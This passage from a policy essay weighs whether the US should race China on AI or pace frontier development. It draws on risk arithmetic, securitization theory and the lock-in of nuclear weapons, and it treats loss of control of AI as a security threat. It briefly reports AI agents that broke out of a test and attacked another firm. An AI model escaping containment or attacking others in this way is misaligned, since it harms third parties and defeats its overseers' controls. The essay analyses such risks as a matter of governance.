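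Slowing down may shrink the lead by less than the subtraction suggests if followers depend on the leader. *America First*, an essay on Substack, argues that a slower American frontier would probably also slow open models elsewhere. Suppose half of Chinese developers' progress comes from copying American work. If the Americans stopped and the copying ended at once, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. If only a fifth of the progress came from copying, the lead would last just under nine. *America First* admits its argument is "all speculation". A follower seven months behind also has seven months of existing work left to copy, so it might not slow down until it had nearly caught up. Overtaking would be harder, though, and a rival that had only caught up would not be in a position to dominate anyone.

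People who accuse China of building its models by distillation have the most reason to expect that a slowdown in America would also slow China. If Chinese developers need American models as much as the accusers claim, America would lose less of its lead by slowing down than it might seem.

### Objections from both sides

Supporters of racing reject the plan because it gives China time to catch up. Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy", KPBS reports, and said they could let China overtake the United States. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with him that winning is what matters. The objection would be strong against an open-ended American pause, but it is much weaker against a slowdown that ends while the United States is still ahead, provided that someone can measure the lead.

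In Beijing, the *Global Times* made the opposite complaint, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. The third step will be very hard to take if Washington sees the essay as a gift to China and Beijing sees it as an attempt to hold China back.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that the plan is in tension with itself, because the United States would have to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It could do both if export controls slowed China more than pacing slowed America. But the newspaper cites a mathematical model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader wants to pause while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. Smith reaches a similar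 conclusion by different reasoning, and says that "we need to make CHINA properly scared".

The New Indian Express also doubts that anyone could enforce a speed limit. Amodei models his proposal on the Cold War talks that capped missiles, but satellites can't monitor AI training as they monitored missiles. Embedded evaluators could monitor training at the companies that let them in, but there is little prospect yet of American evaluators working inside a Chinese laboratory, or the reverse.

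Bauschard asks what the leading country is supposed to be leading in. One country might have the best model while the other has more AI at work in its factories and weapons. In Astral Codex Ten's view, China expects its developers to stay a year or two behind in models and hopes to win by putting AI to use faster. If so, a few months' delay at the frontier might matter less than either side supposes.

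Bauschard is less fair when he accuses Amodei of assuming that AI might escape its developers' control in America but would obey them in China. The passage he quotes says that Chinese projects will run alignment risks and would threaten democracies even if they avoided them.

Critics who worry more about safety object to leaving the matter to the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. A slowdown agreed among the leaders could protect them from smaller competitors, which is a good reason for governments to set the pace and choose the evaluators. Amodei does ask for legislation, and his motives don't affect how much time the plan would gain.

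Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. Whether this is true affects how much time safety work needs. An extra year may be enough if safety is mainly careful work that companies already know how to do, but no fixed period is sure to be enough if it depends on discoveries that nobody has made.

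### The dilemma

These arguments offer real reasons to think that a country can be both careful and quick, at least for a while. Yet if they succeed, they remove the need for an exemption from safety rules:

1. Either a nation can keep a given safety-critical constraint and stay ahead of its rival, or it can't.
2. If it can, then dropping the constraint adds danger without preventing a defeat, so the emergency does not make it necessary.
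3. If it can't, then dropping the constraint adds danger in order to make the rival's victory less likely, and the nation has to show that the exchange lowers the total danger.
4. Therefore the exemption is either unnecessary or open to the objection that it defeats its own purpose.

A politician contradicts herself if she reassures the public that America's lead leaves plenty of time for safety and then tells the companies that there is no time for it. If she says there is no time, she should give the public an estimate of the danger.

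She could still be right under the second possibility. By the break-even rule, dropping a constraint could be worthwhile if it added a small risk of losing control and greatly reduced the risk of domination by a terrible enough rival. The dilemma shows only that she has to make that comparison.

The emergency argument also has to be applied to each safety constraint separately. A nation with a seven-month lead might have time for four months of containment and testing, but not for another six months of studying how the system reasons. It would need no exemption from containment or testing, so the argument would be about whether to exempt it from the study.

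Usually the nation won't know whether its lead is long enough to complete a safety test. Suppose that skipping a four-month test would add 2 percentage points to the risk of losing control. If the lead is shorter than four months, skipping the test would lower the risk of domination by 10 points. If the lead is longer, skipping it would not change that risk. A government that sees a one-in-five chance that its lead is that short can therefore expect skipping the test to lower the risk of domination by only 2 points. Skipping it then makes sense only if domination would be worse than loss of control. Vague fears that the rival might be close are thus a weak reason to drop a test, and better intelligence about the rival could be more useful than the time saved.

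### A little more risk now

A nation might escape the dilemma by cutting some corners now, while its systems are still fairly weak, and using the time gained to be much more careful when they become dangerous. Safety and speed would conflict at first, but the total danger might fall.

The figures below extend the earlier example, which compared racing with proceeding carefully. The combined harm again counts foreign domination as 0.3 times as bad as loss of control.

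| Policy | Loss of control | Rival domination | Combined harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful throughout | 8% | 20% | 14% |
| Hurries early, then spends the lead on safety | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| Hurries early and never spends the lead | 15% | 5% | 16.5% |
| Hurries early, but the rival hurries too | 10% | 20% | 16% |

In the second row, the early shortcuts add 2 percentage points to the risk of losing control, and the extra months of safety work remove 3. Both risks are lower under this policy than under constant care, so the net-risk objection does not apply to it.

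But a government can't choose the second row directly. It can only hurry now and hope that a later government will stop. If the rival doesn't respond and not stopping always leads to the third row, hurrying is better than constant care when the chance of stopping is above about 38%. If the rival copies the shortcuts, as in the last row, hurrying adds danger without adding to the lead.

The policy also depends on knowing which systems are still weak. OpenAI's agents were far from superintelligent, but the company did not expect them to break out of a test and attack another firm. Shortcuts can also have lasting effects. If developers get used to training agents without monitors, or build their software so that monitors are hard to add, they can't undo this just by waiting a few months at the end.

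Hanford is a partial precedent, since its operators eventually let the fuel cool for longer. However, most of the iodine escaped after the fear of a German bomb had passed, which suggests that people who hurry in an emergency may be slow to stop hurrying when the emergency ends.

Even a shortcut that would reduce the total danger is justified only if it is necessary. A nation that wants three more months of lead might get them by protecting its models from theft or by connecting data centres to the grid sooner. It should try these measures first, because they lengthen the lead without making an accident more likely.

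The emergency argument still justifies a limited shortcut, but not an all-out race. The shortcut is acceptable only for systems that evaluators have good reason to think are weak, only after safer ways of gaining time have run out, and only if someone other than the developer decides when the hurry ends.

Amodei's position avoids extra risks early on, but it runs into the same difficulty at the end. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also writes that stopping is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He can hold all of these views as long as the lead lasts, but he will have to give one up if it runs out while the most advanced system is still unsafe.

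## Why emergency framing overlooks self-inflicted risk

To use the break-even rule, a government has to count the danger from its own AI programme as well as from its rival. Officials who think of AI as a contest with an enemy often leave their own programme out. Some international relations scholars trace this omission to how leaders come to treat an issue as a security matter.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

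Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Securitization means presenting an issue as an existential threat so that extraordinary measures become acceptable. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays, explains the theory's main parts:

- **Securitizing actor:** someone with enough authority to declare a threat, such as a president.
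- **Referent object:** whatever the actor says people must protect. This is usually a state, but it can be a civilisation or all of humanity.
- **Audience:** the people who have to accept the claim, such as voters or legislators.
- **Extraordinary measures:** steps outside the normal rules of politics, such as the lockdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic or detention without trial after terrorist attacks.

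Declaring a threat does not by itself securitize an issue. If a president announces that Chinese AI threatens the nation's survival and Congress is not persuaded, he has made only what theorists call a securitizing move.

The number of deaths alone doesn't determine what counts as a security threat. *Against Aschenbrenner* gives the example of a coal power station near a border that kills 10 people a year in the neighbouring country through air pollution. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the power station, but if the first country fired a missile that killed five people, the neighbour might well bomb the launch site. There is good reason to treat a missile differently, since whoever fired it may fire another. But people evidently tolerate a greater harm when no enemy intends it, and an accident with a nation's own AI would be more like the power station than the missile.

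### How a focus on an enemy hides other dangers

Once officials have identified China as the threat, they tend to hear "the danger of AI" as the danger of Chinese AI. By *Against Aschenbrenner*'s count, *Situational Awareness* mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. The word "existential" appears seven times, three times in reference to a race with China and only once clearly in reference to the risk that AGI poses to humanity. Aschenbrenner says he worries most that China or another adversary will steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion.

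Word counts are crude evidence, and Aschenbrenner does recognize the risk of losing control of AI. But he relies on an American lead to provide time for safety work, so in his argument even that risk becomes a reason to worry about China.

Critics can also start to look disloyal, because if a nation is fighting for its survival, anyone who asks it to slow down seems to be helping the other side. This is why Trump has talked of a conspiracy. When the US government withdrew Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, the charges against him included opposing the hydrogen bomb. That gave other physicists with doubts about a weapon a reason to keep quiet.

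People can come to distrust a rule because a rival country uses it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, uses the term "AI nationalism" for the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. One speaker agreed that AI required action but cautioned against adopting regulations that China had put in place. There may be excellent reasons to reject a Chinese rule, especially one about censorship, but a good safety test is still good if China also requires it.

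Secrecy hides evidence that might prove the critics right, and Rendall and colleagues expect it to hinder public debate about the risks. Intelligence agencies look for signs of what a rival is doing and have good reason to report them, while the managers of a secret project have reasons to conceal its accidents. A president who received 40 reports a year on Chinese progress and one on near misses in American laboratories could reasonably conclude that China was the main danger.

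Finally, speed becomes the measure of success, partly because it is easier to see than safety. There are published estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones, but no comparable figure for how close a developer has come to losing control. An official can point to a month gained, but usually can't prove that an accident would have happened without their intervention.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who found President Biden's senior officials unusually blunt about AI in private: "Every move, every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us". Yet the same administration required developers to report their safety tests. A government preoccupied with a rival can still take some precautions, and fear of the rival is a good reason for some of them, such as protecting model weights from theft. But such a government is most likely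 to neglect dangers that would exist even without the rival.

### Who tells the story of the race

Many people who describe AI as a race would profit from one. *The three main doctrines* quotes a finding that the stronger forms of the race narrative come almost exclusively from the West. Transformer describes technology companies repeating the narrative in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them support from their own government, and perhaps from others.

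Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Both companies and experts can do this. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, Edward Teller helped convince American officials of false claims about Soviet capabilities during the debates over the Star Wars missile-defence programme.

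Abiri examined AI companies' responses to the government's request for advice on its AI Action Plan, and found that the industry had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. Amazon, for example, wrote that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve the country's economic and security interests. Abiri thinks that treating AI leadership as national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Congress has resisted that argument at least once, when the Senate refused to ban state AI laws.

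Formal policy documents focus less on enemies than speeches and lobbying do. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which terms appeared in the same 15-word stretches of American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, adjusting for how common each term was. "Safety" was most closely tied to robustness and reliability in the American texts, health and security in the European texts, and stability and evaluation in the Chinese texts.

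Neither rival states nor loss of control appear among the top five terms for any of the three. The American texts included Biden's order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, so the results may not describe current policy. But they suggest that officials can give loss of control little prominence even when they are not writing about an enemy. They also suggest a risk that Washington and Beijing could both promise "safety" in an agreement but mean different things by it.

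### Why great powers neglect threats to humanity

In his 2023 dissertation, Nathan Sears studied the same problem on a larger scale, asking why states so often fail to act against dangers to all of humanity. Scholars use the term macrosecuritization for treating something as a threat to a group larger than a state. In Sears's account, macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to authority warns of an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states don't do enough to remove the danger.

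The dissertation's abstract, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014. In each, people who wanted to protect humanity from a technology competed with people who wanted to protect their nation from a rival. Sears found that the outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed. Where those focused on national security prevailed, fear of the rival outweighed fear of the technology.

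He thought three things influenced which story won: how stable the balance of power was, how much power domestic groups had to win over the state, and what political leaders believed about the threats. The balance between the United States and China is unstable, since each worries that the other is gaining. AI companies are a powerful domestic group, although by 2026 some of their leaders were warning about loss of control as well as about China. Trump's belief that the danger is a hoax is an example of the third factor.

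*Against Aschenbrenner* concludes from Sears's work that talking about AI as a national security issue is dangerous in itself. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because deep rivalry might cause both the nationalist talk and the failure to cooperate. If so, changing how people talk would achieve little. The atomic case fits this reading fairly well, because even if President Truman had fully accepted the argument for international control, he would still have needed Stalin's agreement.

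*Against Aschenbrenner* lists the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes. The ozone hole was comparatively easy to address because no country could hope to dominate the others by destroying more ozone. The biological weapons treaty is closer to what an AI agreement would have to be, but the Soviet Union secretly kept its weapons programme after signing it, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk later showed.

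### The bomb and the long run

Rendall (2026), in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (summarised in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*), builds on Sears's work to explain how the world came to depend on nuclear weapons. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb and would have found it hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

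Rendall's other explanation is timing. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far worse when they happen. Suppose deterrence has a 0.5% chance of failing in any year. A president who serves eight years faces only about a 4% chance of nuclear war, but the chance is about 39% over a century and about 92% over 500 years. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves most of the expected harm to other countries and later generations.

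Surveys suggest that the public doesn't reason quite so selfishly. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most don't name it among their country's biggest problems. A 1986 study by Howard Schuman and his colleagues found that people thought of nuclear war as far off and felt they could do nothing about it.

People could neglect a remote catastrophe for these reasons even if every country got on well, so Rendall's account partly competes with Sears's. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, offers another explanation: nuclear powers have become attached to the routine of deterrence and find it hard to give up. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, complain that existing explanations of these failures are often ad hoc. There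 are too few cases to tell which explanation is best, and several may be true at once.

Both of Rendall's explanations could apply to AI. Experts disagree about the danger now, when controlling AI might still cause fairly little disruption. Later, when hospitals, armies and pension funds depend on AI, shutting down a dangerous system could be very disruptive, even for a government that wanted to do it.

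The comparison is less exact in its timing. Rendall doubts the view, held by many people, that humanity has to get through the danger of superintelligence only once because aligned systems would be safe from then on. Alignment may be a long and messy process, and it may not last. He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A company or a president who cares mostly about the next few years may always think the next step is worth the risk.

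### When loss of control becomes the security threat

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found that many American officials recognised both malicious use and loss of control as possible extreme risks. As an example of concern about advanced AI, it cites a framework by four senators, Romney, Reed, Moran and King. But the passage it quotes is about foreign adversaries, terrorists and other "bad actors" misusing AI, rather than loss of control.

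In 2026, speakers briefing Congress and the UN Security Council presented loss of control as a security threat in its own right, and Xi raised the subject with Trump. These events suggest that a government preoccupied with a rival can still see other dangers.

The attack on Hugging Face probably helped by giving officials something definite to discuss. Scholars disagree about how much a concrete example matters. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that abstract threats are easier to securitize because few people have experience that contradicts them. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Perhaps people find an abstract threat easy to believe in only when it resembles a familiar one. Americans have feared foreign rivals for generations but have no experience of an AI takeover.

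By the standard of securitization theory, loss of control has not yet been securitized, because the warnings have not led to extraordinary measures. They have produced a voluntary accord and a voluntary review of some models before release. The Chinese threat has had more effect, including export controls, but American policy on China has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race.

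People worried about loss of control may have reason not to want it treated as an emergency. Martin notes in *Climate Change and Global Security* that securitization is associated with secrecy, the suspension of individual rights and the growth of executive power. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in *Existential security* whether Sears's earlier proposal for a security policy centred on humanity would safeguard people or globalise power. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* reports the investor Peter Thiel's much stronger view that stories about existential threats from AGI and climate change pave the way for global tyranny.

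Thiel's fear is one-sided, because a government can also use the threat of China to take emergency powers. But measures against loss of control must meet the same conditions as a race. Suppose a new agency could enter any data centre and shut down any computer without a court order. If the agency lowered the risk of loss of control by 3 percentage points and raised the risk of tyranny at home by 4, it would reduce the total danger only if tyranny were less than three-quarters as bad as loss of control. If judges had to approve its orders, the agency might lower the risk of loss of control by 2 points and raise the risk of tyranny by only half a point. It would then reduce the total danger as long as tyranny were less than four times as bad as loss of control.

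Much of what AI safety requires doesn't need an emergency. *Against Aschenbrenner* classes technical standards, evaluations and most legal duties as ordinary politics, in which people with different values can argue about costs and benefits. Ordinary politics also leaves room for other concerns. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of existential risk draws attention and regulation away from harms AI is already doing, such as algorithmic surveillance. The case for extraordinary measures is strongest for a worldwide halt to large training runs, which would be harder to achieve by ordinary means.

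Convincing governments that AI is powerful can also be dangerous. An official who believes that AI could overpower humanity may conclude that it could overpower China. Rendall and colleagues note that complacency about superintelligence may make states less likely to start a preventive war over it. Warnings about loss of control are therefore safer when they include evidence that the winner of a race might not control what it built.

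### What neglect does and doesn't prove

An account of why leaders overlook the risk of losing control of AI can't show that the risk is large. Suppose a man is so afraid of burglars that he bars his windows but never tests his smoke alarm. His fear explains why he has overlooked the risk of fire, but someone would have to inspect the wiring to find out how likely a fire is.

Such an account does weaken one argument for ignoring the risk, that officials would be worried if there were reason to be. If they would overlook loss of control whether or not it was likely, their calm is not evidence of how likely it is.

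A company may exaggerate the threat from China to win a contract, but that doesn't make China harmless. The Soviet Union was dangerous even though the missile gap was imaginary. Critics also can't dismiss the Chinese threat merely because politicians have "constructed" it. Securitization theory describes how people come to accept that something is a threat, and it applies equally to warnings about runaway AI.

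A government that knows it is prone to this kind of neglect can partly correct for it. It could appoint a team to estimate the danger from its own AI programme, give the team full access to accident reports, and have it brief the president as often as the people who report on China do. If the team found the danger was small, the case for racing would be stronger.
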